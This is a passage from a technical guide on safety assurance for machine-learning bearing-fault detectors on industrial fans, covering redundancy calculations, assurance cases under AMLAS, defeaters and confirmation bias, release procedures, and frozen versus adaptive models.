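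A less drastic response is sometimes enough when the network is only uncertain. The controller could halve the fan's speed, which cuts the wheel's kinetic energy to a quarter, and record vibration every few seconds instead of every minute. The plant must have tested the network at the lower speed first, because damage may be harder to detect at that speed.

### Two protective devices and their shared causes

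Suppose the vibration switch fails to respond to 10% of bearing faults. If its failures are independent of the network's, the network may miss 5%, because

0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005

which is the target for the fan stop. The plant can support a miss rate of 5% with 59 fault episodes without a miss. The fleet would produce these in a little over seven years, compared with 75 years for a network without a backup.

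Independence is a strong assumption. Both devices may sit on the same loose bracket, use the same power supply, or have been fitted wrongly by the same technician. If a share c of the network's misses has a cause that also blinds the switch, and the switch fails in a share s of the remaining cases, the combined failure probability is

network's miss rate × (c + (1 − c) × s)

With c = 0.1, this is 0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.0095, almost twice the target. The last two columns of this table show how much better the network would have to be to compensate.

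| Share of misses with a shared cause | Combined failure probability | Miss rate allowed for the network | Episodes without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.005 | 5.0% | 59 |
| 5% | 0.00725 | 3.4% | 86 |
| 10% | 0.0095 | 2.6% | 113 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 1.8% | 167 |

Shared causes of failure limit how much a better switch can help. If 10% of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the switch fail, even a switch that never failed for any other reason would only just meet the target. Separate brackets, cables and power supplies would reduce these shared causes.

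Some faults are also difficult for both devices. Suppose cage faults make up 10% of all faults, the switch misses all of them, the network misses half of them, and both devices detect every other fault. Their miss rates are 10% and 5%, as in the first calculation. But the switch misses every fault that the network misses, so together they miss 5% of faults, ten times the target. A device that measures something else, such as the temperature of the bearing, might detect some of these faults.

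The 10% figure for shared causes is an assumption. In 59 episodes, a network with a miss rate of 5% would miss about three, far too few to show how often the switch also fails when the network does. The team can look for shared causes by loosening a bracket or disconnecting a power supply and checking whether both devices stop working. Testing the two devices as a single unit would avoid the assumption but again require 598 episodes without a miss.

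Both devices cut the power through the same contactor, so if it sticks once in 1,000 demands, it adds 0.001 to the failure probability however good the detectors are. If the network runs on ordinary plant computers, the plant cannot claim a miss rate below 10% for it under IEC 61511. The switch would then need a failure rate of 5% or less, even if the network and the switch shared no causes of failure.

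### False alarms and over-reliance

If the network only alerts a technician, the technician's response becomes part of the protection. Suppose the network falsely flags 0.1% of healthy windows. A fleet that produces 57,600 windows a day would then have about 58 false alarms a day, and checking them at ten minutes each would take more than nine hours.

The fleet has a real fault about every six and a half weeks, so technicians would deal with about 2,600 false alarms for each real fault. A technician who ignored every alarm would almost always be right, but would miss a failing bearing. Grouping the alarms helps, because a ten-minute disturbance produces ten alarms but needs only one visit. The plant could also set a low threshold that adds the fan to the next inspection round and a high threshold that stops the fan.

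If a network gives few false alarms, people may instead rely on it too much. Suppose a technician walking past would notice 60% of failing bearings without the network, but only 20% when the display shows "healthy". If the network misses 5% of faults, the two together would miss 4%, rather than the 2% they would miss if the display didn't influence the technician. At the medicine manufacturer Sachin Bhandari described, the quality team approved all of an AI tool's risk ratings, including those that were too low.

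The steel study's result also depends on the people who review the flagged images. The system misclassified and flagged roughly 260 images, and the figure of under 0.1% holds only if reviewers catch all of these errors. If they got 5% of these images wrong, they would add about 13 errors to the six that raised no warning. Wiggerthale and Reich did not run the system on a production line, and they list whether operators would accept it as an open question. A second look may also add little, as Judi See found with human inspectors.

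A plant can also measure how well human review works. It could tell technicians that it will mix stored recordings of real faults into their work, then count how many they recognise. Reviewers could also record their own judgement before seeing the network's. This takes longer, but it shows how often the two differ.

Many safety engineers would not let the claim depend on a person. The National Academies committee notes that medical AI often advises a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient. It considers this generally inconsistent with approaches that require a safety-critical system to be shown, before use, to be safe without human intervention. This favours stopping the fans automatically and having technicians investigate afterwards.

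### Do heat maps help inspectors find errors?

A heat map colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. Grad-CAM, the method in the steel study, calculates how strongly the output would respond to small changes in the features the network extracted from each region. If the network reports a scratch but the coloured area lies on a conveyor belt, something is probably wrong.

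Wiggerthale and Reich examined the heat maps of images that had raised no automatic warning and picked out 67 more in which the networks had not focused on the defect. This suggests that heat maps can reveal problems that uncertainty measures miss, but it is weak evidence that they help inspectors. The researchers do not report how many of the 67 images the networks had classified wrongly. They were also developers working with labelled images, whereas an inspector would have to find the defect before noticing that the heat map highlighted the wrong place.

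*From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* describes a tool that shows inspectors a heat map and suggests an outline for each defect, which they can accept, reject or correct. The team has not yet measured the tool's effect on inspection time or consistency. Such a tool could make inspectors less careful if a coloured patch drew their attention away from a defect elsewhere in the image.

The case for heat maps is stronger during development. The National Academies committee mentions a classifier that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background, a mistake that a heat map can make obvious. The committee compares explanations to "data debuggers", which help engineers find and repair misleading patterns but take a lot of work.

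A plant could test whether heat maps help its inspectors by giving two groups the same images and model verdicts, some of them known to be wrong, and showing the heat maps to only one group. It should count both the wrong verdicts each group corrects and the right ones it overturns, because heat maps that only made inspectors more suspicious would increase both.

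## Building the assurance case and keeping it valid when the model changes

By this stage, the fan plant has test results, perhaps a few proofs, and a vibration switch working alongside the network. None of these shows by itself that people near the fans are safe enough. An assurance case, also called a safety case, combines the evidence into one argument that an outsider can check. It covers one version of the system in one set of conditions, so the plant also has to decide what to do with the case when the system or the conditions change.

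### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) lists the parts of an assurance case written with the Assurance 2.0 method. A claim states a property, such as "the fan stops in time in 199 of 200 fault episodes". Evidence establishes a relevant fact, and an argument explains why that fact, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to support the claim. Side claims add justification or state assumptions. A defeater is a doubt about any of these parts.

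The argument that connects the evidence to the claim is easy to leave out. A report that the network detected 74 of 74 faults supports a claim about next year's faults only if those faults resemble the 74 and nobody used the 74 to tune the network. Writing down both conditions lets an assessor dispute each one.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a fault the network missed. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false, such as finding some of the test recordings in the training data.

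### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's AMLAS method sets out which evidence a team should collect for a learned component and how to arrange it. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a template argument that the team fills in.

| Stage | Evidence required |
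|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Safety requirements for the whole system, descriptions of the system and its surroundings, and the requirements that fall to the network |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable performance and robustness requirements for the network, and results of a review or simulation showing that they keep the original intent |
| 3. Data | Data requirements and their justification, three separate datasets, a log of how the team produced them, and a check against the requirements |
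| 4. Learning | The model, a log of development decisions, and the developers' own test results |
| 5. Verification | Test or proof results for every requirement, and a log showing that the developers did not see the verification data |
| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors, a set of realistic operating scenarios, and test results for the complete system |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to a car system that brakes for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in all.

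In the first stage, conventional backup devices can reduce what the network has to achieve, as the vibration switch does on the fans. But AMLAS takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given, so if the fans' target of one failure in 200 faults were wrong, a team could complete all six stages without noticing.

The second stage turns a safety requirement into a measurable one. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, the requirement to identify pedestrians becomes a limit on the size of the box the network draws around each person. The box may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person. For the fans, "stop in time" might become "raise an alarm at least an hour before the bearing breaks up, even if the sensor reads 10% low".

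The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Completeness quickly becomes impractical. For example, recognising 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction gives 16,856 combinations. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover everything, and ask for a reason why each gap is harmless. An assessor should read those reasons closely, because writing one is much easier than collecting the missing data, such as recordings of a cage fault in winter.

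Hawkins and colleagues want the people who collect the verification data to look for realistic ways to make the model fail. Data chosen this way cannot also be used to estimate the failure rate in normal use, so the fan plant needs two locked test sets, one of difficult cases and one with faults in their usual proportions.

In the last stage of AMLAS, the system has to monitor the assumptions made during development and respond safely if one no longer holds. The team repeats this stage for every update. AMLAS is mainly for models that finish training before use. It requires a claim that the model keeps meeting its requirements in operation, but refers readers elsewhere for how to support that claim.

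The method's page from York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, links to worked cases on the braking system, a satellite that detects wildfires, and software that advises on treating sepsis. None of them monitors industrial machines, so the fan plant would have no close example to follow.

### A short case for the fans

The top claim in this invented assurance case is that the system stops the fan in time in at least 199 of 200 fault episodes. The claim covers these 40 fans, running at three fixed speeds in air between −10 and 40 °C. Either the network or the vibration switch can cut the power.

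| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The network misses at most 4% of faults | Version 3 detected 74 of 74 recorded faults, 24 from this plant and 50 from two others | Faults at the other plants resemble those here |
| 2. The switch misses at most 10% of faults | It responded to 188 of 200 faults at other plants | The switches here have the same limit and mounting |
| 3. The two devices fail independently | They have separate brackets, cables and power supplies | Nothing else makes both fail |
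| 4. The contactor that cuts the power sticks at most once in 1,000 demands | Manufacturer's data and a yearly test | Technicians carry out the test properly |
| 5. An alarm leaves time to stop the fan | The shortest warning in the 74 episodes was five hours | No bearing breaks up sooner after an alarm |
| 6. The system notices when conditions leave the stated range | Tests of the speed and temperature checks | Speed and temperature are the limits that matter |

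The first four claims combine to give the target:

0.04 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.005

Because of IEC 61511's limit on ordinary plant computers, claim 1 also requires the network to run on equipment built to that standard.

### How an assessor would attack it

An assessor would probably start with claim 5, because it rests on an untested assumption. All 74 episodes ended in a repair, so the five hours are the time from the alarm to the repair, and nobody knows how much longer or shorter another bearing might have lasted at full speed. To find out, the plant could run several damaged bearings to destruction at normal load in a spare fan, behind a strong casing.

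The assessor would then ask how the plant chose the network's alarm threshold. Suppose the developers chose it using the 24 faults from their own plant. They have then counted those faults twice, once in setting the threshold and once in testing it, and only 50 faults remain as test evidence. Detecting 50 out of 50 supports a miss rate of 5.8%, not 4%, which raises the system's failure probability to

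0.058 × 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.0068

If 10% of the network's misses have a cause that also makes the switch fail, the figure rises to about 0.012, or one failure in 83 episodes. These objections weaken the assurance case but don't show that the fans are dangerous. Three plants with 40 fans each would supply 24 new faults in about a year, which would fix the first problem but not the second.

Finding a badly cracked cage during a scheduled bearing replacement could directly rebut claim 1 if the network's scores had never passed the threshold. Even if all 74 earlier faults counted, one miss in 75 would only support a claim that the miss rate is below about 6%. The plant should write down in advance that such a finding suspends the case, because people will otherwise be tempted to explain it away.

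### What industrial examples found

The assurance case for the person detector that Kurzidem and colleagues developed at Fraunhofer IKS is unfinished. Its top requirement is that a forceful collision between the robot arm and a person must be improbable. Even when it combines successive images, the detector meets its target only if its errors are independent.

The team identified three kinds of systematic failure: people partly hidden from a camera, people in unusual postures, and people in unfamiliar clothing such as fire protection suits. Its design uses three ceiling cameras, so that one can see people hidden from another, and runs a conventional motion-detection program alongside the network. The system might still miss someone lying unconscious on the floor, because the network may not recognise the posture and the motion-detection program has no motion to detect. The team left evaluating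 its countermeasures to the next development cycle, but its work is still useful because it identifies specific situations that the safety argument does not yet cover.

HVM Catapult's *Trustworthy AI adoption* (2026) reports tests of six systems at the UK's High Value Manufacturing Catapult, a network of industrial research centres.

| System | Encouraging result | Problem found |
|---|---|---|
| Bolt detector for assembly work | It based its decisions on the bolts, not the background | Performance fell by 83% in bright light and 98% on images of normal sharpness |
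| Woven fabric inspection | AUROC of 96% for detecting defective samples | It reacted very badly to new but acceptable fabric |
| Ultrasound inspection of composites | Its decisions depended on physically sensible parts of the signal | It worked only on the composite ply used in training |
| Battery electrode thickness | Predictions took about 10.5 milliseconds | Identical inputs gave widely different outputs |
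| Furnace model trained across several companies | It flagged simulated attacks on the training process | Prediction errors were 35% to 46% |
| Inspection robot controlled through a language model | It responded correctly to 88% of valid commands | It scored 17% on unclear commands |

None of the six was ready for production without further work or supervision. Thales developed the bolt detector with a Scottish research centre for aerospace and defence assembly, and the testers declared it unsafe for production. It scored 100% for explainability, which shows that a network can use the right part of an image and still give the wrong answer. It also scored 81% for consistency across conditions, despite losing almost all its performance on images of normal sharpness. An assurance case that reported only the 81% would leave out that loss, which is the most important finding.

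The electrode results conflict. The model scored 100% in a functional test that included "deterministic behaviour under controlled conditions", but only 20% for repeatability. The testers suggest that dropout was still on or that rounding varied between runs. An assessor would have to find out how the two tests differed before accepting either result.

The fabric inspection system's testers warn that a routine change of material batch could have caused mass false alarms and stopped production. A test on familiar fabric would not have revealed this risk.

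HVM Catapult provides this kind of testing and uses the cases to argue for more of it. It estimates that finding the bolt detector's weaknesses early saved £200,000 to £300,000, but gives no calculation. The faults themselves are specific enough for a developer to check.

### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

The British Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, as saying that the case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". According to the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the inquiry also named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, because it had created a "culture of paper safety".

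The safety researcher Nancy Leveson sees confirmation bias as a central problem. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The fan team, for instance, might try three ways of counting missed faults and report the most favourable one without meaning to deceive anyone. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that producing a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible.

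Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some criticisms of safety cases, such as the idea that teams write them only at the end of development, but accept that the risk of confirmation bias deserves consideration. The concession is significant because Habli and Hawkins also co-wrote AMLAS.

The main response is to make people look for reasons why the case is wrong, called defeaters. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes doing this systematically, by stating counterclaims and building whole countercases. For the fans, someone would have to argue as strongly as possible that the network misses cage faults. But *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) points out that this search depends on analysts' judgement and creativity, so it can suffer from the same bias. The taxonomy offers a list of defeaters from published cases as a starting point.

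Good records make it harder to drop an inconvenient objection, or defeater. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard card for recording each defeater. The card covers who raised the defeater and why, which part of the system it affects, how the team responded, what risk remains and what should cause a new review.

One card for the fans might record that only 7 of the 74 test faults were cage faults. Detecting all seven shows only that the network misses fewer than about 35% of cage faults. The response might be to inspect the cage of every bearing technicians replace, and to review the card after any undetected crack or change of supplier.

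Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two systems but have not yet tested them with a wider group of users. A completed card also does not show that anyone searched hard for flaws. A plant could test how well its reviewers search by hiding five deliberate flaws in a copy of its case and counting how many they find. If they find only one, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that it is sound. Reviewers who do not report to the project's manager would also find it easier to object.

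### Events that reopen the case

An assurance case can become invalid even if nobody changes the network. In the last row of this table, for example, the network, the fans and the sensors all stay the same.

| Event | What is in doubt | First check |
|---|---|---|
| New type of sensor | Miss rate and false stops | Record healthy and damaged bearings with the new sensor in the spare fan |
| New product, speed or machine | Whether the test results apply | Test on that condition, and protect people in another way until then |
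| New bearing supplier | Miss rate, warning time and how often faults occur | Open the first failed bearings and compare them with the network's scores |
| New software, processor or compressed weights | Whether the outputs match those of the tested version | Compare scores on stored recordings |
| Retraining | Every claim about the network's behaviour | Carry out the full release procedure |
| Missed fault or drift alarm | The claim or assumption it contradicts | Investigate before relying on the network again |
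| New walkway near the fans | The tolerated failure rate | Repeat the risk calculation |

The plant's purchasing department might change bearing supplier without knowing that the assurance case depends on the old one. The case should therefore name the supplier, and the purchasing system should require approval for a change. The MIT Energy Initiative lists missing or ignored change-management procedures among the signs of a poor safety culture. Some changes also bring legal duties.

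Software can watch for some of these events, but Gohar and colleagues note that it relies on triggers specified in advance and does not handle changes in context. A yearly review by people who know the plant could catch a new walkway. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Kelly, 2026) proposes adjusting the confidence in an argument while the system runs. This could show gradual weakening between reviews, but the fans have so few confirmed faults that there would be little evidence for the updates.

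### Releasing a new version

Suppose the fan team has retrained the network and wants to replace version 3 with version 4. A safe release has five steps:

1. Version everything. One release number covers the weights, threshold, training data, labels, code, software libraries, random seeds and sensor settings. Each controller checks a code calculated from the model file to confirm that it is running the right one.
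2. Set acceptance limits before anyone sees the results.
3. Have someone outside the development team run the locked tests, and compare the two versions fault by fault.
4. Run version 4 silently beside version 3, which stays in control of the fans.
5. Switch over a few fans first, and keep version 3 ready to take over again.

The limits need to cover individual faults as well as totals. If version 4 detects two outer-ring faults that version 3 missed, but misses two cage faults that version 3 detected, the detection rate stays the same even though version 4 has a new weakness. The team might require version 4 to detect every fault that version 3 detected, with at least an hour's warning each time. The team should also add new faults to the locked tests between releases.

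Hawkins and colleagues call the fourth step a shadow deployment. It is good at revealing false stops. Three months of silent running on 40 fans gives ten years of fan operation. The plant accepts at most one false stop per fan per year. If version 4 caused false stops at that rate, ten would be expected during the three months, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be only 3%. "At most four" is therefore a reasonable limit.

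Silent running provides much less evidence about missed faults, because the fleet has only about two faults in three months. Version 3 also stops the fan as soon as it raises an alarm, so if version 4 has not raised one by then, nobody can tell whether it would have done so later. Technicians should investigate every disagreement between the versions, but the main evidence on missed faults still has to come from the locked tests.

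After a sensor change, the locked tests need new recordings too. The team can make these by refitting old damaged bearings in the spare fan.

Returning to the old version of the network is not always safe. If the plant retrained the network because of a new sensor, the old version no longer suits the readings it would receive, so the plant has to keep the old sensor as well. Technicians should practise switching back before they need to.

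The US standards institute NIST plans to study shadow deployment and how to detect drift by comparing a model with a digital twin, a simulation that stays synchronised with the real equipment. According to NIST's *Super Intelligence (SI) for Manufacturing*, a project page updated in November 2026, the results will contribute to international standards.

### Frozen models and models that adapt in use

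A frozen model can become less accurate as conditions change, while an adaptive model keeps adjusting to new data. In *Replay-guided Test-time Adaptation for Fault Diagnosis Under Unseen Operating Conditions* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues compared the two on a 2.2-kilowatt electric motor. They trained a network at loads of 15 and 40 newton metres, then ran it at 20, 30, 15 and 40.

The adapting network labels each new recording itself and keeps only the labels it assigns with high confidence. It then retrains on those recordings together with stored examples from the original training data, a technique called replay. The researchers also tested a version without the stored examples. This table gives the accuracy for one fault, a rotor that turns off-centre, when it appeared 70% of the way through the data.

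| Load | Frozen | Adapting without replay | Adapting with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nm (new) | 95.2% | 69.9% | 98.9% |
| 30 Nm (new) | 87.0% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| 15 Nm (familiar) | 97.0% | 69.7% | 100% |
| 40 Nm (familiar) | 97.5% | 69.9% | 100% |

With replay, adaptation recovered nearly all the accuracy that the frozen network lost at 30 newton metres. Without replay, adapting was much worse than not adapting. The adapted network scored almost exactly 70%, which is what a program that always reported "healthy" would score, because the first 70% of the data came from a healthy motor. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to the network forgetting what it had learned. On the other two faults they tested, adaptation worked well even without replay, so a team that tested only those faults would have missed this failure.

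The benefit may be smaller on other motors. The researchers created the faults deliberately and recorded them under several conditions, so the same damaged parts probably appear in both the training and test data. The stored examples also include every type of fault in the test, but the fan plant could not supply such a complete set.

Sun and Fink (2025), in *Continuous Test-time Domain Adaptation for Efficient Fault Detection under Evolving Operating Conditions*, warn that a detector trained only on healthy data can adapt to a fault and treat it as normal. They reduce this risk by keeping the main network frozen and correcting its predictions with a small second network. The second network receives only control variables, such as the input flow of air and water, and not the sensor readings that would show a fault, so it is less likely to learn the fault.

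They tested the method on data from experimental plants that carry mixtures of air and water, and in one case oil as well. The method raised the F1 score from 0.11 without adaptation to 0.69 for a fault that diverted the flow, and from 0.62 to 0.76 for an air leak. A simpler method, which rescales the network's internal values to fit each new batch of data, lowered the score for the air leak to 0.36.

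Some other gains are less convincing. For a blocked air line, F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.70, but AUROC stayed at 0.61, so the method did not get better at ranking faulty readings above healthy ones. The fault was also present for about two-thirds of the recorded time, so always raising an alarm would have given an F1 of about 0.80.

Neither study tests the slow wear that matters most for bearings. Wang and colleagues test faults that appear suddenly. Many of the faults Sun and Fink test grow gradually, but none lasts longer than two and a half hours in the set of tests for which they list times.

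A simple calculation shows how an adapting detector can miss slow wear. Suppose it raises an alarm when a fan's vibration is more than 0.5 millimetres per second above normal, and each day it moves its idea of normal a tenth of the way towards the latest reading. If vibration rises by r a day, the difference between the reading and "normal" approaches

r / 0.1

and never exceeds it. With a rise of 0.04 a day, the difference stays below 0.4 and no alarm ever comes, although vibration climbs from 2 to 6 in 100 days. A frozen detector with a normal level of 2 would raise an alarm on day 13. If the rise were 0.1 a day, the adapting detector would react after a week. It therefore misses exactly the faults that give the plant most time to act.

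Adaptation also weakens the assurance case, because the network was tested on the 74 faults before its weights changed. The team could test the adaptation procedure itself, but the results would cover only the data sequences they tried. ISO/IEC TR 5469 and the draft Annex 22 both exclude learning during use from safety-critical roles. Learning during use is easier to justify for a soft sensor that a laboratory checks every day, because staff would soon notice if it adapted wrongly. A frozen network with planned retraining is the better choice for the fans.

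### Automated retraining with a fixed fallback

Planned retraining takes a lot of work if a plant has hundreds of models. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (Gu, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automates this work and has run in production at car-parts plants since 2023. The system controls machines rather than detecting faults. Each product has one model that predicts the process and another that chooses the machine settings.

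A program reviews all the models every week. It starts retraining if performance has dropped, equipment has changed or enough new data have arrived. Several candidates are then compared on production runs kept out of training. The best one replaces the current model only if it performs better overall and meets fixed minimum standards. A conventional controller always runs alongside the model and takes over if the model is unavailable or outputs settings outside the permitted range.

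The company, Liveline Technologies, manages more than 200 pairs of models in this way. About 78% of retrained models pass the tests, and the rest would have been poor replacements. The company attributes no safety incidents to the models. One plant ran a six-month trial without a rule that penalised unfamiliar settings, and operators overrode 23% of the new control models, although these had met every accuracy limit. The trial covered only 15 models. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that all their figures come from one company's polymer processes and internal records.

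The fan plant could copy the competition between candidates and the fixed minimum standards, but it should not automate the final decision. A factory that makes parts continuously has plenty of recent runs to compare models on, and a bad setting soon shows up in the product, whereas the fans have only eight faults a year. Liveline retrains each product's models about 3.2 times a quarter. If the fan network were retrained that often, fewer than one real fault would occur, on average, between one version and the next. A new network could also perform better overall, and so pass, while being worse at detecting cage faults.

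The fans also have a weaker fallback. Liveline's models improve process stability by 10% to 25% over the conventional controller, so the process loses little stability when that controller takes over. But the fans' vibration switch alone misses up to 10% of faults, 20 times the target. The plant would have to stop the fans or keep people away from them whenever the network is out of service.
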